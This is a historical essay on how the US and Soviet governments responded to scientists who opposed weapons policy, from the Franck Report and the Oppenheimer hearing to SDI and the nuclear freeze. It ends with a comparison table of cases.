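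Joseph Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that Rotblat was pushed out of the Manhattan Project as well as troubled by conscience. Wellerstein (2012) summarises this argument in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Groves was already quarrelling with the British about French scientists on the project who wanted to visit their old chief, a known Communist, in newly liberated Paris. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Brown (2025) calls the true circumstances of Rotblat's departure "far more complicated" than his 1985 account, "but no less noble".

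Rotblat kept his scientific career, rebuilding nuclear physics at Liverpool and later becoming a professor of medical physics in London. The Royal Society did not elect him until he was 86. The delay may have been due to his change of field rather than his campaigning, because Rotblat told Brown that Chadwick had warned him he would never be elected if he left nuclear physics for a hospital post.

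### The Franck Report and the Szilárd petition

Seven scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the Manhattan Project, wrote *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* as a committee chaired by the physicist James Franck. They advised against a surprise attack on Japan and recommended demonstrating the bomb first. They expected the American monopoly to last no more than a few years. They wrote that without effective international control, a nuclear arms race was "certain to ensue" once the United States revealed the weapon.

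Before Franck took the report to Washington, the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on the bomb, had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck did not get to see Stimson, so he left the report with the secretary's staff. Arthur Compton, the physicist who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a covering note objecting that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb might save, and that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring.

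The Interim Committee's scientific panel then considered a demonstration. Its members, Compton, Oppenheimer and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, reported on 16 June that they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and the Interim Committee kept to its earlier advice. Stimson may never have read the Franck Report, but his advisers answered its central proposal.

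Oppenheimer recalled that the panel recommended talking to America's allies about the future before using the bomb, and that the committee also agreed to this on 21 June. At the Potsdam conference in July, however, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a powerful new weapon. The panel's advice had almost no effect on that conversation.

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian-born physicist who had signed the Franck Report, next tried to reach Truman directly. In a petition dated 17 July, he and 69 colleagues asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had received detailed surrender terms and refused them. They also warned that if rival powers had such weapons without controls, American cities would be in constant danger of sudden destruction.

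Szilárd gave the petition to Compton so that it would go through official channels. Compton sent it on 24 July to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves on 25 July, the day the army issued its order to bomb Japan. Groves kept the petition until 1 August, when he sent it to Stimson's office. Truman was still abroad, and Stimson's staff saw no point in forwarding it because they considered the question settled. Truman almost certainly never saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

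Given these dates, the petition could hardly have changed the bombing order, even though Szilárd wrote it three weeks before the attack. The dates do not explain why Groves kept it for a week. His dislike of Szilárd was well known and began long before the petition. In 1942 he had drafted a letter proposing to intern Szilárd as an enemy alien, which Stimson refused to sign. Early in July 1945 he was still asking Cherwell for information about Szilárd's contacts. After Hiroshima the army classified the petition as secret when Szilárd wanted to publish it, and in 1946 Groves prevented him from continuing in the atomic programme.

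Petitioners are not a random sample of scientists, but a poll suggests that their unease was not unusual at the Chicago laboratory. In July 1945 the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, asked 150 of its scientists to choose among five options. Only 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26 per cent preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. The wording was vague, since a "military demonstration" could mean an attack on a city, but most of those polled wanted something short of immediate, unrestricted use.

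### Advice against a crash hydrogen bomb programme

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials responded by calling for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons programme, sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer.

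All eight members who attended the October meeting advised against a crash programme. Six wrote that the United States should never build the weapon, because its destructive power had no natural limit and it might become an instrument of genocide. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wanted Washington to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. All eight also recommended making more atomic weapons, including some for the battlefield, and the six argued that the United States could respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its existing stockpile. They also correctly doubted that the design then under study would work.

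The commissioners split three to two against going ahead. The physicist Edward Teller, the AEC commissioner Lewis Strauss and the Joint Chiefs of Staff countered that American restraint would not stop Moscow. Later evidence gives this argument considerable support. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness.

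Truman referred the question to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal. On 31 January 1950 they recommended going ahead, although Lilienthal voiced strong reservations. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and approved the work after a meeting of about seven minutes. By then the government had considered the advice for three months. None of the eight lost a clearance over the advice at the time. Oppenheimer remained chairman of the General Advisory Committee until his term ended in 1952, when the White House did not reappoint him.

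Acheson had put him on a new State Department disarmament panel that April, along with Bush, CIA deputy director Allen Dulles and two others. The members suggested postponing the first full hydrogen bomb test, planned for November, and seeking an agreement with Moscow that neither side would test one. Monitoring looked feasible because such a large explosion would be easy to detect from a distance. An untested design would be hard to rely on, so a test ban might have slowed development without requiring inspectors inside Soviet laboratories.

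In October, officials discussed the panel's proposal to delay the programme. Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett wanted the idea put out of mind at once and, going well beyond disagreement, wanted any papers on it destroyed. The officials who wanted to proceed had an argument, since the panel was asking a departing president to delay a major programme without knowing whether Stalin would reciprocate. The United States carried out the test on 1 November, three days before a presidential election.

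The panel's final report, completed in January 1953, was better received. In it, the panel urged the government to be franker with the public about the danger of the arms race. President Eisenhower took an interest, and the officials who worked on this recommendation produced his "Atoms for Peace" speech that December. So Oppenheimer's advice was influencing the White House in the same year that his enemies began the proceedings that ended his government career.

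### The 1954 Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer still had a security clearance in 1953 as a consultant to the AEC. In July he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* comparing the two nuclear powers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. That month Strauss, his opponent in the hydrogen bomb dispute, became chairman of the AEC.

The immediate cause of the case was a letter from William Borden, who had recently left as the senior staff member of Congress's atomic energy committee. In November 1953 he told J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden had no new evidence of spying. He cited Oppenheimer's Communist associations before and during the war, and treated Oppenheimer's advice against the hydrogen bomb as a further sign that he was working for Moscow.

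Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Strauss gave Oppenheimer the chance to resign quietly, but Oppenheimer refused. Nichols, the officer who had forwarded Szilárd's petition in 1945, was now the AEC's general manager, and on 23 December he signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Communist friends, relatives and donations. The last alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, had kept opposing it after Truman's decision, and had helped persuade other scientists not to work on it.

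A three-member board heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the army, chaired it, and the other members were Thomas Morgan, a retired industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor. The hearing was officially an inquiry, not a trial, but the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, cross-examined Oppenheimer and his witnesses like a prosecutor. The board members had spent days reading FBI material that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. The FBI was also monitoring Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and sending reports to Strauss.

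Many senior figures supported Oppenheimer. Bush told the board that nobody should have to defend his fitness for public service because he had expressed strong opinions. Groves did not believe Oppenheimer would knowingly commit a disloyal act, but said he would not clear him under the stricter rules of 1954. Teller said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

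All three board members found Oppenheimer loyal and noted his unusual ability to keep secrets. Gray and Morgan nevertheless voted against restoring his clearance. They cited a disregard for security rules, a tendency to be influenced by others, a lack of candour in his testimony, and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. They objected that more enthusiastic support from him might have encouraged other scientists to join the bomb project, though they did not find that he had urged anyone to avoid it. Evans dissented, pointing out that the AEC had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 on largely the same information and that he had become less of a risk since.

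Gray and Morgan's reasoning would have made it dangerous to advise any government, because an adviser could lose his clearance for giving honest advice and then failing to show enthusiasm when the president rejected it. Nichols seems to have recognised the problem. His recommendation to the commissioners put much more weight on Oppenheimer's truthfulness, and Oppenheimer's lawyers had no chance to answer this new version of the case.

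On 29 June, a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract was to expire, the commissioners voted four to one against him. The majority opinion rested on "fundamental defects" of character and on associations with Communists that went beyond what was prudent. Strauss and his colleagues stated that Oppenheimer's views on the hydrogen bomb had played no part in the decision. Thomas Murray voted with them but wrote separately that he considered Oppenheimer disloyal. Henry Smyth, who had written the Smyth Report and was the only scientist among the commissioners, dissented. He found no sign in the record that Oppenheimer had ever disclosed a secret.

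In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the AEC's powers, vacated the decision against Oppenheimer. She concluded that the AEC had broken its own rules, and that its leaders had cared more about discrediting him in the debate over nuclear weapons than about protecting national security. Granholm did not retry the charges, so her order does not establish what a fair board would have decided.

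### The security case against him

An official in 1953 had good reason to take Communist associations seriously, because the Soviet Union had spied on the Manhattan Project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, confessed in January 1950 to passing atomic secrets to Moscow, and The New York Review of Books calls him by far the most important Soviet atomic spy identified so far. Eisenhower had also tightened the rules for government employees in 1953. Keeping someone on now had to be clearly consistent with national security, a test a person could fail without having done anything disloyal.

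Security officers had several reasons to doubt Oppenheimer. His brother, his wife and his former fiancée had all belonged to the Communist Party, and he had donated money to causes through the party. Historians still disagree about whether he was secretly a member.

The most damaging episode began in the winter of 1942-43, when Oppenheimer's friend Haakon Chevalier told him that a British engineer could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited several months before alerting security officers, and then invented a more elaborate story in which an intermediary had approached three people. He withheld Chevalier's name until Groves ordered him to give it. At the hearing he admitted that he had lied and, when Robb asked why, answered, "Because I was an idiot." He had also stayed friends with Chevalier and had seen him in Paris in December 1953, weeks before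 the charges.

These facts would have justified reviewing Oppenheimer's clearance under the new rules, and might have justified refusing it, but they do not explain the whole case. The army had known about the Chevalier affair since 1943. The AEC, with Strauss among its commissioners, examined Oppenheimer's FBI file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. Between 1947 and 1953 the rules became stricter and officials learned about Fuchs, but Oppenheimer also became the best-known opponent of the hydrogen bomb and made an enemy of Strauss. Because these changes happened within a few years of each other, no one can cleanly separate the effect of his advice from the effect of the new rules.

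The political climate is another possible cause. Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for Communists in government, and Eisenhower's advisers feared what McCarthy would do if he learned they had ignored Borden's letter. An administration with no objection to Oppenheimer's views might still have suspended his clearance to protect itself.

Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb was probably a substantial cause of the case against him. Borden used it as evidence, Nichols charged him with it, and two of the three board members gave it as a reason. Only the final opinion left it out, and its writers had the most to lose by admitting that they were punishing him for his advice. Oppenheimer's falsehoods gave his opponents an argument against him that they did not have against other critics.

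### Gaps in the record

The Oppenheimer case is unusually well documented because the AEC published most of the hearing transcript in June 1954, after promising witnesses confidentiality. Other records are less complete. The US government's official edition of the Hyde Park memorandum, which accompanies the letter *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, shows what happened to Bohr's proposal but replaces the leaders' order to investigate him with a row of dots. A British file about Bohr, the National Archives' *Correspondence with the Prime Minister, Sir John Anderson and Sir Henry Dale* (1944), remained closed until 1994.

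Officials also write letters to protect themselves, so even a private letter may be a poor guide to its writer's motives. In November 1946 Groves advised Lilienthal to consider removing people about whom the FBI held "derogatory information". Lilienthal replied that Groves could hardly have thought them a serious hazard, since he had kept many of them on after the war. Wellerstein thinks each man was trying to leave the other with the blame. Groves denied this when Robb's side raised the letter in 1954, and testified that he had put his advice in writing to force Lilienthal to act.

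Archives are least useful for measuring how often governments punished critics, but committee membership lists give a rough check. Of the eight advisers who opposed a crash hydrogen bomb programme in 1949, only Oppenheimer lost his clearance. Rabi succeeded him as chairman of the advisory committee. James Conant, the president of Harvard, became Eisenhower's high commissioner in Germany, and the AEC gave Fermi a special award a few months after the Oppenheimer decision. Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report, became chairman of the AEC in 1961.

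Opposing a weapon was not enough to end an official career, at least for a scientist with few political vulnerabilities. Communist associations could end a career by themselves. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, a physicist who had not advised on the hydrogen bomb, lost his university post in 1949 after admitting that he had been a party member. But these lists include only people who were already trusted enough to join a committee or willing to sign a report. Rotblat remembered colleagues at Los Alamos who agreed that the project should end once Germany was out of the race, but who stayed because they feared for their careers.

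## Government archives: test bans, missile defence and the nuclear freeze, 1955-1991

After 1955 the critics of the nuclear race were more varied. They included a campaigning chemist, White House advisers, weapons designers in both superpowers and eventually a mass movement. Some lost their jobs, passports or freedom, while others helped bring about treaties. In 1969 President Nixon rejected his scientists' advice on one weapon and accepted it on another.

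### Linus Pauling and the test ban

The State Department refused the chemist Linus Pauling a passport in February 1952, before he became the best-known American campaigner against nuclear tests. It said his travel "would not be in the best interests of the United States", according to Oregon State University's *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)*. Pauling recalled in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that officials also told him his anti-Communist statements had not been strong enough. A few months before the refusal, Soviet chemists had attacked his theory of chemical bonds as hostile to Marxism.

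The department gave Pauling a limited passport that July, but he did not get one in time for a trip to India in the winter of 1953-54. The Passport Office wrote that he had been unable to answer the allegations against him before his sailing date. Pauling (1954) complained to the secretary of state that this letter contained several incorrect statements. The refusals may have been a response to his earlier politics, as he had spoken against nuclear weapons since the 1940s, but they cannot have been retaliation for his test-ban petition, which he started only in 1957.

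The link between the petition and the Senate's interest in Pauling is much clearer. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee first subpoenaed him on 5 June 1957, within weeks of the petition's launch. The same day, President Eisenhower told reporters that some of the scientists were outside their field and that their campaign looked almost organised. Pauling took 9,235 signatures to the United Nations in January 1958, including those of 37 Nobel laureates.

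The subcommittee summoned Pauling again in June 1960. In The Press' *Inquiry Subpoenas Pauling* (1960), he described the subject of his testimony as Communist support for "a propaganda campaign against nuclear testing". He refused to name the people who had helped him collect signatures for his petition. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Linus Carl Pauling* (1960) called the inquiry harassment and noted that it could have led to a contempt citation and jail. The Senate never cited him, but the demand for helpers' names gave the roughly 2,900 American scientists who had signed by 1958 a reason to hesitate before signing another petition.

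Critics of the petition had substantive objections. Time magazine pointed out that it called for an international agreement without mentioning inspection, and objected that Pauling stated the genetic harm from fallout without qualification when scientists were still debating it.

Eisenhower meanwhile heard a similar proposal from advisers he had chosen himself. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, he created the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose eighteen scientists and engineers met in Washington for two days a month. *Advice and Dissent* (1974), by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes the committee's job as checking the sometimes self-serving recommendations of government agencies. In April 1958 the committee advised Eisenhower that a test ban would benefit the United States. He opened talks with Moscow and suspended American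 tests that autumn.

The historian Zuoyue Wang (2015) attributes the committee's influence partly to an outlook it shared with Eisenhower. Its members doubted that new technology could solve political problems, and Eisenhower was already worried about the power of the arms industry. In his 1961 farewell address he warned about a "scientific-technological elite", which many people took as an attack on his advisers. Eisenhower told his science adviser George Kistiakowsky that he had meant scientists tied to the arms business.

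Opponents of a ban, including Edward Teller, argued that Moscow could cheat by testing underground. The Soviet Union gave them another argument in September 1961, when it abruptly resumed testing. Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance. Both countries kept testing underground, so the treaty reduced fallout without ending the competition.

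Pauling and the advisers wanted broadly the same thing, but the government subpoenaed Pauling and listened to the advisers. The advisers spoke privately and dealt with inspection in detail. Public campaigning also contributed to the treaty, because alarm about fallout, which Pauling had helped to spread, gave both presidents a reason to want an agreement. On 10 October 1963, the day the treaty took effect, the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced that Pauling had won the Peace Prize.

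### Missile defence and the end of the science advisory committee

An antiballistic missile (ABM) system is meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The committee's scientists believed that an attacker could overwhelm such a system with extra warheads and decoys, and that building it would provoke the rival into adding missiles. For a decade presidents followed their advice. Eisenhower turned down a $6.7 billion Army proposal. Kennedy attacked him for this during the 1960 campaign, then made the same decision in office.

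In 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading senators were pressing Lyndon Johnson to build a missile defence system. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara invited every past and present presidential science adviser and head of Pentagon research to meet him. All except John Foster, then head of Pentagon research, advised against building the system. On 14 September Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make the lack of a system an election issue. Four days later McNamara announced a "light" system to defend against China. Primack and von Hippel, who sympathised with the scientists, joke that it was really "Republican-oriented".

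McNamara named the seven scientists as opponents of a heavy system aimed at the Soviet Union. He did not mention that six of them had, as Primack and von Hippel point out, also opposed the light system he was announcing. Under Nixon, Foster claimed that a review committee had endorsed the Pentagon's equipment, but the physicist Sidney Drell, a member of the committee, objected that it had made no such recommendation. Officials quoted confidential advisers in support of decisions those advisers had opposed, a treatment somewhere between engagement and dismissal.

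After losing the argument inside government, several advisers took it to the public. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published an article in *Scientific American*. Garwin's *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”* describes it as a public summary of their work on the committee's panels. A year later Bethe, Kistiakowsky and other former advisers testified to a Senate subcommittee against Johnson's system. President Nixon announced a revised version called Safeguard on 14 March 1969.

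Senator William Fulbright asked Defense Secretary Melvin Laird to name any scientists who supported missile defence and were not Pentagon contractors or employees. Laird supplied eight names. The subcommittee invited four, and three testified, including Teller, then an associate director at the Livermore weapons laboratory. They defended the decision to build a missile defence but did not try to rebut the technical objections. Fulbright was mildly attacking motives, this time those of the programme's defenders. That August, a Senate amendment against the Safeguard missile defence programme failed on a tied vote.

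The advisers also fought Nixon over the supersonic transport, a proposed airliner. In 1969 Garwin chaired a review that criticised it, but the White House refused to release his report. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, told a congressman that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical". Garwin, who had by then rejoined the advisory committee, testified against the aircraft, and Congress stopped funding it in 1971.

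Late in 1972 the committee met to discuss how to improve its relations with the president. Guyford Stever, then director of the National Science Foundation, recalls in *In War and Peace* (2002) that he arrived as the members were leaving and heard the physicist Luis Alvarez blurt out, "We've been fired." In January 1973 Nixon announced that he was abolishing the White House science office as well, and some of its duties passed to Stever, whose agency funds much of America's basic research. When Stever told two of Nixon's senior officials that the president still needed something like the committee, they replied that it would not happen.

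Stever considered the public dissent over missile defence and the airliner an immediate reason for the committee's abolition, but thought it simplistic to blame the missile dispute alone. The National Security Council had taken over much of the committee's military work since 1961. The advisers' remaining subjects, such as energy and the environment, were harder to settle with technical analysis, and the Vietnam War had soured relations under Johnson. Nixon's reorganisation also closed the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, neither of which had led opposition to him. Edward David, who succeeded DuBridge in 1970, recalled that by then the White House already found a representative of the academic community unacceptable and wanted more advice from industry.

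Nixon also had a reasonable complaint, because a president needs advisers who can study secret plans without later campaigning against them, even as private citizens. The scientists could answer that officials had misrepresented their advice and that Congress was about to spend billions based on that misrepresentation. Abolishing the committee ended the conflict, but it also removed members who had kept quiet.

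The critics got part of what they wanted on missile defence before they lost their committee. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each. American scientists had spent years explaining to Soviet colleagues at private meetings why defences could speed up the arms race. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected that argument when McNamara made it in 1967. But cost and poor results from early systems also gave both governments reasons to stop, and Nixon argued that Safeguard, the American system the scientists had opposed, helped to produce the treaty by giving Moscow something to bargain over.

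### Biological weapons, 1969

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, became concerned about biological weapons in 1963 while consulting for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He concluded that they would mainly help weaker states and terrorists, because the weapons could be cheap to make once someone had shown how. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain by developing another means of mass killing that others could copy.

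Meselson organised scientists publicly and wrote privately to Henry Kissinger, a Harvard colleague who had become Nixon's national security adviser. The administration was already reviewing its policy in 1969. A suspected nerve gas accident had killed thousands of sheep in Utah the year before, and Laird wanted to reconsider the programme. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee also recommended giving up biological weapons. On 25 November Nixon renounced them and ordered the destruction of American stocks.

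Nixon still listened to scientists on some issues. Eight months after he approved Safeguard against the advice of most former science advisers, he accepted the same committee's advice on biological weapons. These weapons had few powerful defenders, and giving them up did not depend on Soviet restraint. The second point proved important because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly built a huge programme. People who had warned that Moscow would cheat were right, but this did not rebut Meselson's case for American restraint.

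### The nuclear freeze and the claim of foreign agents

The nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, introduced the idea at a peace group's meeting in 1979. In spring 1982 the Reagan administration set up an interdepartmental group to counter the movement's influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*. On 12 June that year a disarmament rally in New York drew hundreds of thousands of people.

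That October, in *Remarks in Columbus to Members of Ohio Veterans Organizations*, Reagan (1982) said the freeze movement was inspired by "some who want the weakening of America" and who were manipulating many sincere people. He also answered the movement's argument, saying that a freeze would lock in Soviet superiority, cancel a new bomber and leave American negotiators with nothing to trade. He attacked the loyalty of unnamed organisers, but not of ordinary supporters.

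On 2 November voters in eight of nine states approved freeze measures. Nine days later a reporter asked Reagan for evidence of foreign involvement in the movement. He said that there was plenty, and that foreign agents had been sent to "help instigate and help create and keep such a movement going".

When journalists questioned Reagan's claim, the White House produced a list of published material. The Michigan Daily's *Reader's Digest source of Reagan claim* (1982) reported that the Associated Press had traced the claim to allegations about European peace groups and to an article in *Reader's Digest*. Reagan may also have had classified information. *The KGB and the Nuclear Freeze* reports that FBI director William Webster said his bureau had sent the National Security Council a special report on Soviet influence in the freeze movement.

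In *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, Forsberg replied point by point to the *Reader's Digest* article, which had linked the campaign's founding conference in March 1981 to a speech by Brezhnev a month earlier. She pointed out that the campaign had published its call for a freeze in April 1980 and begun planning the conference that September. Two Soviet guests had attended the conference to give a public presentation. They were unenthusiastic about a freeze and urged the United States to ratify an existing arms treaty.

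A White House file shows that officials were still gathering support for the president's statement two months after he made it. In January 1983 a National Security Council staff member wrote that congressional testimony by the FBI's Edward O'Malley supported the statement "precisely". The resulting memo to Reagan, in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982), quoted O'Malley on KGB contacts with the peace movement and his view that Communist groups were not responsible for the large turnout in New York. But it left out his judgement, reported in Time's *The KGB*, that the KGB had not manipulated the American movement "significantly".

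Two months later the FBI set out what it knew about the Soviet effort in a report that a Republican congressman, Bill Young, published in the Congressional Record (1983). KGB officers asked contacts to attend meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. The US Communist Party took money and instructions from Moscow, and two of its leaders sat on the executive committee that planned the New York rally. They pushed for a demonstration against American weapons alone. After an argument, the committee compromised on an official call that addressed every nuclear power but mainly blamed the United States.

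The FBI nevertheless did not believe that the Soviet Union dominated or directly controlled the freeze movement. It found that most people at the rally belonged to independent groups and had legitimate concerns about nuclear weapons. The bureau had no obvious reason to play down Soviet activity, so these findings deserve considerable weight. It also conceded that it could not easily measure the effect of Soviet efforts, because they exploited opinions people already held.

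Reagan was right that Moscow had tried to influence the movement, but the published evidence did not support his claim that Soviet agents helped create it. A rival may favour a campaign it did not start, and this also weakens present claims that China is behind opposition to American data centres. Moscow did not like every peace group. Soviet officials boycotted a 1983 conference in West Berlin because its organisers blamed both superpowers, and a newspaper reported that East Germany had arrested twelve pacifists who wanted to attend.

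The freeze campaign kept its access to Congress, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted a freeze. In 1987 they agreed instead to eliminate a whole class of missiles, as Reagan had proposed in 1981.

### Critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983, the day before Young released the FBI report, Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was meant to use lasers and satellites, and it revived the dispute over missile defence.

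David Parnas, a leading software engineer who had long worked for the military, joined an official panel on SDI's computing in 1985 and resigned within weeks. In essays explaining why, he argued that nobody could trust the software, because it would have to work the first time and engineers could never test it under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. Another group of experts advising the programme replied that a more decentralised design could make the problem manageable. Officials and computer scientists debated his argument in detail, and he kept his academic career.

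In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began a pledge not to accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, and several thousand academics and students signed it. The programme still found plenty of researchers. Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's research chief, said in 1986 that he was free not to fund scientists who publicly opposed the department's aims. His remark was an open threat of retaliation. It is fair to ask how far a department must support people who reject its policy, but Hicks was talking about basic research as well as weapons.

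The American Physical Society took a more cooperative approach. It appointed a group of experts, some from weapons laboratories, and the Pentagon gave them access to secret information. In April 1987 the group reported that it would take at least another decade of research to know whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work against missiles. Frederick Seitz, Lowell Wood and Gregory Canavan disputed the calculations. Wood and Canavan, for instance, thought the group had overestimated how easily the Soviet Union could protect missiles from a laser by spinning them.

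The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited these criticisms in calling the study scientifically poor. It also questioned how the society had conducted the study, citing later statements by the society's council members about parts of SDI that the study had not covered. Canavan told Physics Today that he had wanted to make the report more accurate, not to discredit it. By June both houses of Congress intended to cut at least $2 billion from the programme's budget request. Congress had other reasons to save money, so the cut is not a measure of the report's influence.

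Roy Woodruff, who directed weapons work at Livermore, opposed exaggerated claims about the X-ray laser more than the arms race itself. He supported research on the laser, which would use a nuclear explosion to power beams that could destroy missiles. Teller and Wood were promoting the laser to senior officials. In December 1984 Teller wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force.

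Woodruff drafted a reply that called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely", according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review by Congress's audit agency. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it. Batzel had also discouraged an earlier letter in which Woodruff wanted to correct Teller's claim that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff briefed Nitze in person for about two hours but left him nothing in writing. Woodruff could not get a meeting with CIA director William Casey, whom Wood had briefed.

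Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*, he later said that the laboratory had forced him out and reduced him to entry-level status, and in 1987 the University of California, which ran Livermore, promised him a suitable job. That promise suggests his treatment was hard to defend.

The GAO's findings were less favourable to him, because he and other laboratory managers had made claims similar to most of those he criticised. In January 1984, for example, he described two of three test results as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, after objecting to similar words from Teller. Livermore scientists disagreed about the accuracy of the disputed statements. But Batzel himself told Congress in 1986 that no data supported the claim about the desk-sized weapon.

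The GAO did not investigate whether the laboratory had punished Woodruff, and it used the laboratory's official statements as its standard without checking whether they were correct. Its report therefore cannot clear Batzel of retaliation or show that Teller's science was sound. The Energy Department had commissioned separate reviews, one of them by John Foster, a former director of Livermore who had supported missile defence in 1967. Foster reported that the officials who received the presentations did not feel misled. Soon after the GAO report appeared, the energy secretary warned weapons scientists not to disagree in public (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*).

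### Sakharov and the scientists around Gorbachev

The Soviet government tolerated some private dissent from scientists it needed. In July 1961 the bomb designer Andrei Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note advising him not to resume testing. Khrushchev rebuked Sakharov in front of colleagues and told him to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov kept his post, went on designing bombs and received another of the country's highest honours the next year.

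In 1967 Andrei Sakharov asked the Soviet leadership for permission to publish an article supporting limits on missile defence, and was refused. The following year he circulated a long essay calling for disarmament, intellectual freedom and cooperation between the socialist and capitalist systems. After it appeared abroad, the authorities barred him from secret work. He moved to an ordinary research post and became the country's most prominent human rights campaigner. In January 1980, after he criticised the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him without trial to the closed city of Gorky.

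The order of events suggests that Sakharov was punished more for publishing than for disagreeing about weapons. An American weapons scientist who attacked his government's policy in a foreign newspaper might also have lost his clearance, but the United States did not banish critics to a closed city. Sakharov's exile is weak evidence of how governments treat critics of the arms race, because by 1980 he was challenging the whole political system.

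Other Soviet scientists gained influence after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The American political scientist Matthew Evangelista tells their story in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using Soviet archives and interviews. Physicists such as Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who had met American arms control advocates for years, argued that Moscow could counter SDI cheaply without building its own version. In 1986 Velikhov helped a private American group place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which showed that foreigners could monitor a test ban from inside the Soviet Union. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in August 1985 and continued the pause until early 1987, although Reagan did not join it.

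Evangelista explains the scientists' success partly by the structure of the Soviet state. Power was so concentrated that few outsiders could reach the people who made decisions, but an adviser who reached the leader could change policy quickly. That concentration also made scientists dependent on a single patron. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending before he heard many of their proposals, and economic weakness and Western pressure also pushed him to cut it. The scientists probably had more influence on which concessions he made and how he justified them than on whether he wanted an agreement.

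Sakharov returned to Moscow in December 1986 after a telephone call from Gorbachev. At a conference in February 1987 he argued that the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts conditional on limits to SDI. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles. Others in the leadership had been urging the same change, so it is hard to know how much Sakharov's argument mattered.

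### Comparing the cases

| Critics | Insider access | Perceived rivalry | Publicity | Fit with leader's aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauling, 1957-60 | None | High | High | Partial | Subpoenas, no contempt citation |
| Science advisers on testing, 1958-63 | High | High | Low | Close | Partial test ban |
| Science advisers on Safeguard and the airliner, 1969-73 | High at first | High | High | Poor | Airliner stopped, committee abolished |
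| Scientists on limiting missile defence, 1967-72 | Mixed | High | High | Close by 1972 | ABM Treaty |
| Meselson, 1963-69 | Through Kissinger | High | Mixed | No conflict | US renunciation |
| Freeze movement, 1980-83 | Congress only | High | High | Poor | Loyalty attack, House resolution |
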